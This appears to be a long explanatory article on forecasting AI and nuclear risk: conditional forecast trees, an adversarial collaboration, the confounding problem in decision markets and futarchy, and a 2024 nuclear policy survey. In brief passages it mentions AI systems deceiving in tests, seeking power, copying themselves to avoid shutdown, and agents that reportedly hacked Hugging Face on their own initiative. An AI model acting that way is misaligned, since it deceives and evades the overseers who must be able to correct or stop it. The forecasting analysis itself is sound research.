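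Single respondents produced some of the most striking numbers. The lockout question's relative risk of 13.4 comes almost entirely from the person in the worked example, whose probability of extinction would rise a hundredfold. The other seven superforecasters had an average relative risk of about 1, which means no change. Without that person, the question's share of the maximum would drop from 3.6% to about 0.5%, well below the pathogen question. The same person's answers in the quick round had implied 1.8% for the lockout question and 43% for the pathogen question. After that round, the team reworded the pathogen question but not the lockout question.

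Averages of this kind can also mislead when combined. The superforecasters gave the lockout an average probability of 16%, and the relative risk was 13.4. No individual forecaster held both beliefs, and multiplying the two figures would make extinction following a lockout about twice as likely as extinction overall, which is impossible.

The question about a million deaths also got its top score because one person rated it very highly. It had failed the original screening, probably because the team ranked questions there by their median score, which one enthusiast can't move, and used the mean in the final ranking. McCaslin and colleagues defend the mean because, in such a small group, an outlier may represent a real faction in a larger population. That is a fair reason to ask the outlier to explain their score, but it doesn't make the ranking reliable. After correction for the number of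 comparisons, no question differed significantly from any other in either group, so the table is more useful as a shortlist than as a ranking.

### The superforecasters' tree

To build a full tree, forecasters need to judge combinations of events, because two warning signs together may be more or less than twice as worrying as one. Seven of the superforecasters gave probabilities for all sixteen combinations of four indicators: the lockout, the pathogens, the million deaths and the power-seeking AI system.

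A simplified version of their tree keeps only two of the four indicators, the pathogens and the million deaths. It starts from an average extinction probability of 0.94%, which rises to 6.21% if both indicators occur and falls by about half if neither does. The forecasters give a 2.82% chance that both occur. Multiplying 2.82% by 6.21% gives 0.18%, about a fifth of the starting figure, so roughly four-fifths of the extinction risk lies in futures where at least one of the two indicators never occurs. If all four indicators occur, the probability of extinction is 10.7 times the starting figure, or about 10%, and if none do, it is 0.3 times the starting figure.

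The starting figure of 0.94% is surprisingly high, because the superforecasters' average was 0.25% in July 2023. Most of them hadn't moved by the spring of 2024, but one had gone from 0.1% to 0.4% and another from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that events in the intervening months or the exercise of thinking through the scenarios may have changed their minds. Both estimates roughly quadrupled within a year, a bigger change than the group expected, on average, if developers had to shut down a power-seeking AI system. Nobody yet knows whether people change their minds by as much as they predict, but FRI hopes to find out by asking the participants again once the 2030 questions resolve.

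### A sign is not a lever

The researchers did not require the links in a tree to be causal or ask the experts whether they were. This matters for the panel's verdict on pathogens, because a government could prevent that verdict by disbanding the panel, which would not make anyone safer.

A warning sign can also affect the risk by provoking a response. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, Will Aldred asks why the experts think extinction is more than twice as likely with a lockout as without one. He accepts that a lockout would be evidence of a more dangerous world, but argues that it might also frighten politicians and AI companies into taking the danger seriously, which could lower the risk overall. The institute replies that only four to six experts forecast each question, and that they may not expect a lockout to provoke a useful reaction. It adds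 that in another of its studies, a group of concerned experts expected the risk to be lower after a series of escalating warning shots that killed many people or did great damage. In the institute's 2026 survey, some forecasters likewise expected warning events to lead to protective mandates before AI could kill a tenth of humanity.

Whether a disaster raises or lowers someone's forecast therefore depends partly on how they expect people to respond. The question about a million deaths specifies that the response has failed. Its high relative risk applies only if AI has killed a million people *and* a panel has found that governments have barely reduced the chance of a repeat. An official who quotes the figure as the risk after such a disaster leaves out the panel's finding.

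Among the questions that the superforecasters studied carefully, the closest to a pure policy was a Metaculus question on whether the United States will legally restrict computing capacity before 2050. It scored only 0.13% of the maximum. The low score is not evidence that such limits would fail, because a limit imposed by a single city would count, so a yes would reveal little about whether the country had adopted a serious policy. One of the interviews led to a question about an international body, with the United States and China as members, that would promote and verify standards for AI development, but the careful survey didn't include it.

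### Why the two camps stayed apart

The other study was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts for eight weeks in the spring of 2023. All eight superforecasters from the trees study took part. The participants read background material, debated online and by video, and searched for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

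The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said the arguments they heard in the project were not what changed their forecasts. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the continued disagreement, since each side could summarise the other's case well.

The two sides found questions that mattered to them, but the answers would resolve little of their disagreement. For a typical pair of opponents, 22.7 percentage points apart, one of the best questions due to resolve by 2030 would close the gap by an expected 1.2 points, or about 5%. No question was ever likely to close much of the gap, because sceptics who thought an alarming sign was probable by 2030, and that it would convince them, would already have been alarmed.

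Much of the disagreement concerns what happens after 2030, so a warning sign due by then can't do much to settle it. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 (90% for the median sceptic and 88% for the median concerned participant). But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. The groups came close to agreeing about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being in that time.

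One question both groups would learn a lot from was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. The journal *Risk Analysis* later published the study as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025).

### Have any of the signs appeared?

FRI posted four of the indicators on Metaculus and Manifold in August 2024, but few people took an interest. In May 2026, Manifold's *Conditional on the following events* still listed odds for both outcomes of all four. Sixteen Metaculus forecasters gave the lockout a 7.9% chance in January 2025, while Manifold's price implied 34% in December 2025 (*Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?*). The two sites were closer on whether developers would shut down a power-seeking AI system by 2050 (*Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down*). Twelve Metaculus forecasters gave it a 70% chance, and Manifold's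 price implied 66% in May 2025.

The law of total probability gives a quick test of whether such thin markets can be trusted. On Manifold, the probability of extinction was 34% with a lockout and 8% without one. Since the probability of a lockout was 34%, the overall probability of extinction should be about 17%. The probability of extinction was also 45% if developers shut down a power-seeking system and 13% if they don't. With a 66% chance of a shutdown, the overall probability should be about 34%, twice as high. The prices date from different months, but the gap is more likely due to the fact that only a couple of people had traded on the conditional questions.

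The shutdown question may already be close to a yes. A yes requires developers to try to disable or destroy an AI system that cost at least $5 million, after the system has done something on a list that includes hacking on its own initiative. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 looks like hacking of that kind, but the answer also depends on what counts as disabling a system. A strict judge might say that a company hasn't disabled its system if it stops its agents mid-task and later runs the same model under tighter restrictions.

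The question about deceptive AI is easier to satisfy. It resolves positively if a top company publicly reports that one of its state-of-the-art systems engaged in deceptive behaviour, and the wording does not exclude laboratory tests. This warning sign has very probably appeared, since AI companies test their models for deception and publish the results. The superforecasters' average relative risk for this question was 3.2. But a forecaster who had pictured a harmful incident in the real world could reasonably refuse to triple their estimate of extinction risk because a company reported deception in a test.

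### Deciding in advance when to act

A decision-maker can use a tree to decide in advance which signs should trigger action. Suppose a government resolves to halt the largest training runs if the chance of extinction exceeds 5%. Under the superforecasters' simplified tree, it would do nothing at 0.94% but would halt the runs once both signs had appeared and the chance had risen to 6.21%. Under the experts' estimate of 17%, it would halt them today, so a trigger is mainly useful to people who don't yet think the risk is high enough to act.

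The two camps may also be able to agree on a rule for halting after a warning sign without agreeing on the probability of doom. The experts gave the lockout a 37% chance and the superforecasters gave it 16%. For the deceptive system, the figures were 66% and 32%. A sceptic who promises to support a halt after such an event doesn't expect to have to keep the promise, while a concerned expert thinks there is a good chance that the sceptic will have to. This doesn't work for every sign, because the superforecasters thought the verdict on pathogens was more likely than the experts did.

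A probability of 6.21% after two bad events is a reason for alarm, but the government can't determine from it whether a halt would lower the figure to 1% or to 6%. To estimate the effect of a halt, it would need two forecasts that both assume the signs have appeared, one with the halt and one without. It might also decide badly under pressure. On Metaculus' *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people* (2024), 22 forecasters put the chance of an insufficient policy response at 69%.

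Several of the signs would come too late. The test for frozen assets requires people to go without their money for a year, and the panel that judges the response to a million deaths has up to two years to decide. Question writers need such clauses to prevent disputes, but a government that waited for the official verdict would lose time to act. Aldred also mentions the argument that the most dangerous AI systems will be good at not giving any warning. The absence of a warning sign is also only weak evidence of safety. If nobody has had to shut down a power-seeking system by 2050, the chance of extinction is still about 10% on the experts' figures. A minister who dislikes regulation could still cite the missing sign as a reason to wait. The study surveyed forecasters and experts, not officials, so it offers no evidence on whether a tree would make a government more cautious or more willing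 to wait.

Perhaps the best candidate for a trigger comes from the adversarial collaboration. One of its strongest cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could, for example, copy itself and avoid shutdown. An outside body would announce the result, possibly before anyone had come to harm. The sceptics, who gave little weight to theoretical arguments, said a real demonstration would make them more concerned. The concerned group would worry less if years passed without one, so a government could write the rule to loosen restrictions as well as impose them.

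## When a conditional probability misleads about causes: decision markets

A government that halts AI training only after a warning sign will halt it when the danger is greatest. Forecasters who know this should give catastrophe a higher probability if there is a halt than if there isn't, even if they are certain that halting helps. Anyone who treated the difference between those two probabilities as the effect of the policy would wrongly conclude that halting raises the risk. This mistake is easiest to study in decision markets, whose inventor has discussed it for more than twenty years.

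### Betting on policies

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if some event happens, so a price of 30 cents suggests that traders give the event a 30% chance. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed using such markets to choose policies, an idea he later called futarchy. Hanson writes in *Futarchy* that elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and a proposal would become law whenever market prices clearly indicated that it would raise that measure. He expects bettors to do better than committees of experts, because people who know little either stay out of the market or lose money. Betting markets at Hewlett-Packard, for example, consistently beat the company's official forecasts of printer sales.

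The government would need two markets for each proposal. In one, people bet on the outcome if the government adopts the policy, and the organisers cancel all trades and return the money if it doesn't. In the other, the trades stand only if the government rejects the policy. *Conditional Markets*, a set of slides by Hanson from 2002, applies this to war and troop movements. One contract pays $1 if the United States moves its troops, and another pays $1 if it moves them and there is a war. If the second trades at a fifth of the price of the first, traders put the chance of war at 20% if the troops move. A similar pair of contracts gives the chance of war if the troops stay, and the government compares the two chances.

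### A treaty that looks dangerous

Suppose there is a 30% chance of a serious AI incident. Governments will sign a treaty on AI with 80% probability after an incident and with 10% probability otherwise. That makes four possible futures:

| Future | Chance | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Incident, treaty | 0.30 × 0.80 = 24% | 20% |
| Incident, no treaty | 0.30 × 0.20 = 6% | 30% |
| No incident, treaty | 0.70 × 0.10 = 7% | 2% |
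| No incident, no treaty | 0.70 × 0.90 = 63% | 4% |

The treaty cuts the risk by a third after an incident and by half if there hasn't been one. But the conditional forecasts are:

- With a treaty: (0.24 × 0.20 + 0.07 × 0.02) / 0.31 = 0.0494 / 0.31, or about 15.9%
- Without a treaty: (0.06 × 0.30 + 0.63 × 0.04) / 0.69 = 0.0432 / 0.69, or about 6.3%

Traders who understood this perfectly would price catastrophe at about 16 cents with a treaty and 6 cents without one, and a government that followed the prices would reject a treaty that works. The prices differ because 77% of the possible futures with a treaty have had an incident (0.24 / 0.31), but only 9% of those without a treaty have.

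To find the effect of the treaty, imagine that somebody imposes it whether or not there has been an incident. The chance of an incident then stays at 30%:

- Treaty imposed: 0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.02 = 7.4%
- Treaty ruled out: 0.30 × 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.04 = 11.8%

Statisticians write the probability after an intervention as P(U|do(treaty)), to distinguish it from P(U|treaty), the probability after learning that there is a treaty. The incident is a *common cause*, because it makes both the treaty and the catastrophe more likely.

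A citizen who learns only that governments have signed the treaty should still raise their estimate from the headline probability of 9.3% (0.0494 + 0.0432) to 15.9%. A government deciding whether to sign should instead compare 7.4% with 11.8%.

Governments tend to take precautions when they are frightened, so this mistake will often make precautions look useless or harmful. It can also make precautions look more effective than they are. If only competent and cooperative governments manage to agree on a treaty, the low risk in futures with a treaty is partly due to that competence and cooperation, and the conditional forecasts exaggerate what signing would achieve. So when an adviser puts doom at 5% with a slowdown and 25% without one, a minister should ask whether the adviser is estimating the effect of imposing a slowdown or only how news of one would change the adviser's forecast.

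### A world without aligned AGI

The conditional trees study produced a result that is absurd if read causally. McCaslin and colleagues asked what forecasters would think about the risk of extinction if, by 2070, no AI system both had general abilities and looked aligned according to tests and surveys of experts. The concerned experts saw such a failure as bad news, and their probability of extinction would rise on average to 1.5 times its starting value. The eight superforecasters would be slightly reassured, with an average relative risk of 0.8. This was the only question in the set that, on average, lowered their probability of extinction.

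McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the absence of aligned AGI as a sign that there was probably no AGI at all. For example, suppose a forecaster thinks that 80% of the futures without aligned AGI have no AGI, and sees no risk from AI in those. Even if the risk in the remaining 20% were four times the headline probability, the relative risk would be 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. The forecaster could therefore think unaligned AGI is very dangerous and still give a relative risk below 1. An official who read the 0.8 as a causal effect would conclude that obstructing alignment research makes extinction less likely.

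### The argument between Dynomight and Hanson

The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, found a real example in 2022. Traders betting internet points gave an 18% chance that someone would launch a nuclear weapon in combat that year if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine, and an implied 5.4% chance if it didn't. Dynomight thinks the obvious explanation, that NATO and Russian planes would clash and the conflict would escalate, is probably right. But a declaration might also reveal that NATO's leaders were aggressive and likely to send in tanks as well, and the prices don't show how much of the gap is due to each.

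Hanson had already listed the problem as "decision selection bias" in his 2002 slides. The 2015 post *Prediction Markets are Confounded* described it again, with an example in which a presidential election has no effect on the chance of a nuclear attack but the conditional probabilities still differ.

If the trouble comes from leaders' temperament or secret knowledge, a government could commit to following the prices whatever its leaders think. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (Dynomight, 2025) argues that this doesn't work either. In its example, traders bet on two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B either always lands heads (a 59% chance) or always lands tails (41%). When trading ends, the organisers flip whichever coin has the higher price, pay $1 per contract on that coin if it lands heads, and refund everyone who bet on the other coin.

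Coin A is slightly more likely to land heads, but a contract on coin B is worth more. Coin B either always lands heads or always lands tails, and other traders may find out which. If B always lands heads, they bid up the price, the organisers flip it, and the contract pays $1. If B always lands tails, the price collapses and the buyer gets a refund. A buyer who is sure that traders will find out in time can't lose money, and should pay almost $1 for a contract on a coin with a 59% chance of heads.

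Bolton Bailey tried this with real traders and revealed the nature of coin B 24 hours before the market closed. Before the reveal, traders bid B far above A, as Dynomight had predicted. Hanson replies in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that the bias only appears when new information comes out after traders set a price and before somebody makes the decision. By the time Bailey's market closed, traders knew everything that would affect the choice, and the prices were right.

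Dynomight's next version has no safe closing time. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes at once and a 1 in 30 chance that the organisers reveal what kind of coin B is, so either is equally likely to come first. If traders expect the organisers to flip B unless it turns out to be the tails coin, B has a 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59 = 79.5% chance of being flipped and a 59% chance of being flipped and landing heads. Its price should be 0.59 / 0.795, or about 74 cents. If the market then closes before the organisers reveal the coin, they will choose B, the worse coin. Hanson accepts that prices in this version are badly biased and proposes holding a new market just before each moment when a decision is possible, with "wait" as a third option.

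For a treaty, this means asking just before a scheduled vote. By then everyone knows whether there has been an incident, so the forecasts with and without the treaty will be 20% and 30% if there has, and 2% and 4% if there hasn't. Both pairs favour the treaty. Asking this late removes most of the problem when the common cause is a public event, but not when it is something only the decision-makers know. Dynomight imagines that the chair of Tesla's board might secretly hate Elon Musk and want to destroy him. If she fired him next week, traders would expect her to wreck the company too, and would sell even if they thought a new chief executive would be an improvement. Hanson's answer is to let insiders trade, so that the price reflects what they know.

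A later post, *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, argues that the bias can persist even when nobody has secret information. It gives the example of a proposal to spend half a billion dollars on a giant bronze bull in Times Square, which would do slightly more harm than good. If traders believe that only a thriving country would approve the bull, they will expect high welfare given approval, and the proposal will pass. A useful bailout could be rejected because traders would take its approval as confirmation that a crisis is coming.

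Hanson argues in *Decision Selection Bias* that conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision depends on information that isn't in the prices. This seems right for the winning option, since traders can see it winning before the market closes, so its approval is no longer news. But traders who are wrong about what would follow from rejecting the bull lose nothing if it is approved, because the organisers cancel those trades, so a groundless belief could persist. It is unclear how often this happens. The post's only evidence from a working company comes from markets at Ford, where employees overvalued unpopular car features. They may have assumed that any feature Ford bothered to test must have some merit, but Ford also changed the rules partway through.

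### Separating cause from evidence

Besides asking at the moment of decision, forecasters can account for common causes by naming them. In the treaty example, they would estimate the risk with and without a treaty, first assuming an incident and then assuming none, and weight the estimates by the 30% chance of an incident and the 70% chance of none. The resulting risk is 7.4% with the treaty and 11.8% without it, and the difference is the effect of imposing the treaty. Dynomight is wary of this method because it works only if the list includes every important cause of both the policy and the outcome, and nothing that the policy itself affects. For example, if the treaty works by reducing spending on AI, forecasts that also assume a fixed amount of spending would leave out most of its benefit.

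Forecasters could also answer a question about an intervention directly, such as "What would the risk be if the treaty came into force next January, whatever had happened by then?" This takes little effort to set up, but forecasters must work out which common causes to ignore and imagine a treaty without its usual origins. A treaty that governments sign after a frightening incident may have public support and strict enforcement, while the same text signed in calm times may not. The arithmetic above assumes that the treaty works equally well however it came about, and the question writer has to say whether forecasters should assume this too.

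The most reliable way to break the link is to make the decision at random. Dynomight suggests rolling a 20-sided die. On a roll of 1 to 19, the organisers refund all bets and the government decides as it likes, using the prices as advice. On a 20, the bets stand and the government tosses a coin to decide on the treaty. Traders then have to forecast what happens when a coin toss imposes or blocks the treaty, so the prices should be 7.4 and 11.8 cents.

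Hanson's less demanding proposal is to randomly reject about 5% of the proposals that the government would otherwise have accepted. A commenter asks whether the market would need to be conditional on the rejection being random, and the treaty example suggests that it would. If a lottery blocks 5% of treaties, the overall risk without a treaty only rises from 6.3% to 6.7%, because most futures without a treaty are still calm. The risk after a *random* rejection is 24.1%, because most of the blocked treaties would have followed an incident. The risk when a treaty goes ahead is 15.9%, so comparing the two correctly shows that the treaty reduces risk in the circumstances where governments would sign it.

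Rare lotteries may also encourage manipulation. *Futarchy is parasitic* describes a hypothetical contractor, Pork, Inc., that wants a government contract which should go to a better firm. Bets stand in only 1% of cases. In the other 99%, bets are refunded and officials choose the firm with the higher price about 80% of the time. Pork can therefore bid up its own price, get its money back almost every time, and usually win the contract. On these assumptions, it could risk up to about 160 times the contract's value before manipulation became unprofitable. An honest trader who bet against Pork would have to tie up just as much money for a very small chance of a profit.

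### Paying for honest forecasts

Even without bribery or secrets, a decision-maker has trouble rewarding good advice, because nobody observes the outcome of the option that wasn't chosen. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows how this affects an expert's incentives, using the example of a company that will invest in either solar or wind energy, whichever is more likely to make a profit. The current market probabilities of profit are 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last expert to speak agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3.

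The company pays experts for improving on the previous forecast for the option it chooses. It scores forecasts with the quadratic scoring rule, which is twice the probability assigned to the actual outcome, minus the sum of the squares of all the forecast's probabilities. An honest expert earns nothing, because the company chooses wind, where the expert has not improved the forecast. If the expert is honest about solar but claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, which is the worse investment. By the expert's own estimate, the old solar forecast has an expected score of 1/3 and the corrected one 5/9, so the expert can expect to earn 2/9 by lying.

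Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm first analysed this problem in 2010. They proved that if a decision-maker always picks the option that looks best, no scoring rule can guarantee that every expert in a market does best by forecasting honestly. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, extended the result by showing that a decision-maker can make honesty the only best strategy for experts if and only if every option has some chance of being chosen, whatever the forecasts.

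Their solution divides the usual score by the probability of the chosen option. If the treaty had a 0.1 probability of being chosen and the decision-maker chooses it, an expert's score for the treaty forecast is ten times the usual one. On average the 0.1 and the 10 cancel out, so the expert expects the same reward as in a separate prediction market for each option and gains nothing by influencing the choice. The method fails if an option has no chance of being chosen. Two experts who disagree only about that option will expect the same payment for any pair of forecasts, so no payment can make both of them report their true beliefs. Dynomight's 2025 post has a similar theorem for markets that cancel bets below some price.

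If an option has a 1% chance of being chosen, the organiser has to multiply the payments for it by a hundred, and the worst possible loss grows without limit as that chance approaches zero. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes an insurance scheme that would pass this risk to a third party. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) shows that organisers could run such markets through ordinary trading of contracts, with the same expected payoffs as under the scoring rule.

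These results assume that experts care only about their payments for forecasting. That assumption doesn't hold for Pork, Inc., and it wouldn't hold for most AI companies.

A decision-maker who only wants to know what to do can avoid the lottery. Othman and Sandholm found a way to pay a single expert to reveal the best option, and Chen and colleagues extended it to a broad class of preferences, including a preference for the highest expected value. In the simplest case, a company promises the expert a share of the profits and asks which investment to make. But the company learns only which option the expert prefers. A government advised this way to sign the treaty would not know whether signing lowered the risk by four percentage points or by a tenth of a point.

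### What would work for extinction

Nobody can collect a bet after human extinction, so a trader who expects extinction has no financial reason to bet on it. A market would therefore overprice survival under every policy. Sharing the profits with an expert fails for the same reason, since the expert would be paid only if people survive. Organisers could pay out on a smaller, earlier outcome, such as the number of serious AI incidents by 2030, but someone would still have to judge how much a fall in incidents reduces the risk of extinction.

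Governments are also unlikely to choose a treaty by lottery, because several of them would all have to accept the result. Even Dynomight, who recommends random decisions elsewhere, hopes that NATO won't decide on a no-fly zone at random. A commenter on *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw*, a post that defends markets with random decisions, points out that the method only covers people who opt in. The commenter can't use it to learn what would happen if Apple sued, because Apple hasn't agreed to decide at random. (EDT is evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it indicates as well as what it causes.)

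Lotteries are more realistic for modest, reversible measures. Suppose a regulator has enough inspectors for half of the AI companies. It could pick which companies to inspect at random and pay forecasters according to how many incidents occurred in each group. Every company would have a 50% chance of inspection, so the regulator would only have to double the payments.

Hanson also suggests a way to do this without deliberately randomizing the decision. Bets would stand only if an election is nearly tied, so that luck more or less decides the winner. Forecasters could do the same for a treaty that a parliament ratifies or rejects by a vote or two. Dynomight objects that a narrow result can have effects of its own. A treaty that barely passes may be easier to ignore.

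For extinction itself, the remaining option is to ask forecasters careful questions, although nobody can score their answers. A government could ask them for the risk with and without a treaty just before the vote, give them the same briefing as the ministers, and specify whether an incident has happened and how well countries will comply. Sharing the briefing may be the hardest part, since the government's reasons for wanting a treaty could include secret intelligence about what an AI system has done. Forecasters who haven't seen that intelligence may take the government's interest in a treaty as a sign of danger, and they should say whether their estimates include that inference. The same care over wording matters in any survey that compares policies, including the Forecasting Research Institute's 2024 study of nuclear risk.

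## Forecasts of what policies would do: the 2024 nuclear risk study

In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) and Open Nuclear Network asked specialists how 23 policies would change the chance of a nuclear catastrophe. They defined a catastrophe as nuclear weapons killing more than 10 million people within any five-year period before 2045, the centenary of the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

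For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), Williams, Karger and colleagues surveyed 41 superforecasters and 110 experts on nuclear weapons policy. The first survey, in the spring, covered the overall risk and the events that might raise or lower it. The second, about a month later, covered the policies. All but three people completed both, and the median participant spent nine hours on them.

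The median expert gave a catastrophe a 5% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 1%. In a shorter survey of 401 members of the US public, the median was 10%. The experts disagreed widely, with a quarter answering 1% or less and another quarter answering 18.5% or more.

### Asking for a causal effect

In the first survey, participants gave forecasts conditional on events. The median expert thought, for example, that China had a 25% chance of invading Taiwan by 2030, and that a nuclear catastrophe would be about 2.3 times as likely if it did. The 2.3 comes from an ordinary conditional forecast, so it doesn't measure the causal effect of an invasion.

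The researchers told participants to count only the causal effects of each policy, which are what a government deciding whether to sign a treaty needs to know. For an arms control agreement between the United States and Russia, for example, participants were to count the effects of limiting weapons but not treat the agreement as evidence that the two countries were getting on better.

The effects are relative to each participant's own headline forecast, not to the risk if nobody adopts the policy. The two baselines are close for unlikely policies but can be far apart for likely ones. Ten experts on China and the United States considered a regular high-level nuclear dialogue between the two countries. At the median, they gave it a 45% chance of happening and thought it would cut the risk by 25%. If the headline is 5%, the risk with the dialogue is 3.75%, and the risk without it must be about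 6.0% for the two to average 5%. Compared with having no dialogue, the cut is therefore about 38%. (Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, and Williams and colleagues advise caution about all the policies that concern a single region.)

### The six general policies

Every participant considered the same six general policies. The table gives their median answers. The figures in brackets are the chances of adoption if a non-profit had $500 million to spend on getting the policy adopted.

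| Policy | Cut in risk, experts | Cut in risk, superforecasters | Chance of adoption, experts | Chance of adoption, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis communications network | 25% | 15% | 15% (25%) | 10% (18%) |
| Failsafe reviews | 20% | 10% | 15% (30%) | 7% (10%) |
| Limits on AI in nuclear command systems | 20% | 7% | 20% (30%) | 9% (12%) |
| All nuclear-armed states ratify the test ban treaty | 10% | 5% | 6.5% (10%) | 5% (7%) |
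| US president loses sole authority to launch | 10% | 3% | 10% (20%) | 4% (5%) |
| Treaty to stop making material for bombs | 9% | 3% | 5% (6.5%) | 5% (9%) |
| All six together | 50% | 42% | not reported | not reported |

The crisis communications network would let the leaders of all nine nuclear-armed states talk directly, in pairs or together, over encrypted lines that could survive damage to other infrastructure. Some pairs of rivals already have hotlines, but governments have at times shut them off or failed to answer. In a failsafe review, each nuclear-armed state would examine its own weapons and warning systems for ways that a false alarm, a technical fault or human error could lead to a launch, and plan how to prevent that. The researchers based this policy loosely on a review the United States announced in 2022.

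### What $500 million would buy

A funder can combine these answers to estimate what the money would achieve. For the network, using the experts' medians:

1. With the network, the risk of catastrophe is 5% × 0.75 = 3.75%.
2. The 5% headline averages over futures with the network (15%) and without it (85%). The risk without it is therefore (5% − 0.15 × 3.75%) / 0.85, or about 5.22%.
3. The network removes 5.22 − 3.75 = 1.47 percentage points of risk.
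4. The funding raises the chance of adoption by 10 percentage points, from 15% to 25%. It therefore lowers the overall risk by 0.10 × 1.47, or about 0.15 percentage points.
5. If a catastrophe kills 10 million people, that is 0.0015 × 10 million, or about 15,000 expected deaths.

*Expected* deaths are an average over possible futures. On these figures, the money has about a 1 in 700 chance of preventing a catastrophe. It would almost certainly save nobody, either because there would be no catastrophe to prevent or because the money wouldn't change what governments did.

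The result is only illustrative because it combines the median headline, effect and chance of adoption, which may come from different experts. Williams and colleagues also calculated how many percentage points of risk the network would remove according to each expert. The median was 0.85, whereas the first step above implies 1.25. The median expert thought that funding would multiply the chance of adoption by 1.4, which would raise it from 15% to 21% instead of 25%. With these two figures, the funding would prevent about 6,000 expected deaths.

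Individual experts differed far more than that. A quarter of them thought the network would remove 0.02 percentage points or less, and another quarter thought 4.4 or more. If the other figures stay the same, the funding prevents about 240 expected deaths at the lower estimate and about 52,000 at the higher one.

The deadlines don't match either. Participants estimated the network's effect assuming it would be ready by January 2030, but the adoption question allowed three more years. A network that arrived in 2033 would miss a fifth of the 15 years between 2030 and 2045, so the calculation probably overstates the benefit a little.

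On the other hand, 10 million deaths is the minimum for a catastrophe, and a nuclear war could kill many more, especially if it caused a nuclear winter. Although the most destructive wars are unlikely, they may account for much of the benefit of prevention. For this reason, Williams and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate cost-effectiveness. Dividing $500 million by 15,000 doesn't give a reliable cost per life saved. Still, a funder couldn't have attempted this calculation with only the headline forecast of 5%.

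### Similar effects, different levels

The experts' estimate of the overall risk is five times the superforecasters', but the two groups largely agree about how much the six policies together would reduce it. One group expects a 50% cut and the other 42%. Participants also ranked the policies by where they would like the $500 million to go, and the order by average rank was the same in both groups. The network came first, followed by failsafe reviews, limits on AI, the test ban, the treaty on bomb material and the change to the president's authority. A funder choosing between these six therefore doesn't need to know which group is right about the overall risk.

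The experts and superforecasters agreed less about individual policies. For example, the experts thought limits on AI would cut the risk by 20%, and the superforecasters thought 7%. Members of each group also disagreed a great deal with one another. The middle half of the experts' estimates for all six policies together ranged from a 31% to an 80% cut.

The overall risk matters again when a funder is deciding whether to spend the money on nuclear risk at all. With the superforecasters' medians, the same five steps give a reduction of about 0.013 percentage points, or 1,300 expected deaths. That is an eleventh of the experts' figure, and the largest part of the difference comes from the two groups' estimates of the overall risk. Halving a 5% risk removes five times as much risk as halving a 1% risk, so a funder given a policy-relative forecast as a percentage cut still needs an estimate of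 the overall risk.

### How far to trust the estimated effects

Events can't confirm these estimates, so as a partial substitute, the researchers asked participants to predict the median expert's answers to some of the questions. Limited evidence suggests that people who do this well also forecast better. But in this study, how well participants did this had no significant correlation with their views on how effective the policies would be, so it doesn't help decide whose estimates to use. Experts with more years of experience did tend to expect less from the policies.

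Some participants may also have had trouble ignoring what adoption would reveal about the world. If the six policies worked independently, the experts' medians for each policy would imply a combined cut in risk of about 65%, and the superforecasters' about 36%. For all six together, the experts gave a lower figure, 50%, which makes sense if the policies overlap, while the superforecasters gave a higher one, 42%. The higher figure could be because medians don't combine exactly or because some policies reinforce each other. But governments that agreed to all six would probably be on unusually good terms, and some superforecasters may have counted that too, despite the instructions.

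The first survey allows a rough check on the estimates for failsafe reviews. The median expert gave a 1.3% chance to an *inadvertent* nuclear detonation by 2030, in which a state launches because it wrongly believes it is under attack, and thought that such a detonation would triple the risk of catastrophe. Futures with an inadvertent detonation by 2030 therefore account for about 4% of the total risk (1.3% × 3). If the later years are equally dangerous, the share rises to perhaps 14% by 2045. Even if the reviews prevented all these detonations, they would cut the risk by less than the 20% that the experts expect. The superforecasters' medians give a share of only about 1%, but the superforecasters expect the reviews to cut the risk by 10%. The estimates for the reviews therefore look generous, although this check combines medians too, and some participants thought that reviews would also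 help leaders make better decisions in a crisis, which could explain part of the gap.

In the published results, no participant thinks that the network, the reviews, the limits on AI or either treaty would increase the risk. This is partly because the researchers treated any such answer as a mistake unless the participant's written explanation supported it. They had no matching rule for surprisingly optimistic answers. They also deleted all the policy estimates of 13 participants who seemed to have made three or more errors. Many of these participants had probably misunderstood the task, but deleting their estimates tends to make the policies look better.

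Eight percent of the experts and 11% of the superforecasters expected that ending the president's sole authority would increase the risk, and the researchers did not assume they were mistaken. These forecasters argued that the United States would react more slowly in a crisis and that its threats would become less credible. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that most of the policies they chose reflect a "dovish" approach, whereas some experts believe that stronger arsenals prevent war. None of the experts lived in Russia or China, and the network would need both countries to join and answer calls.

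### The Carnegie workshops on escalation

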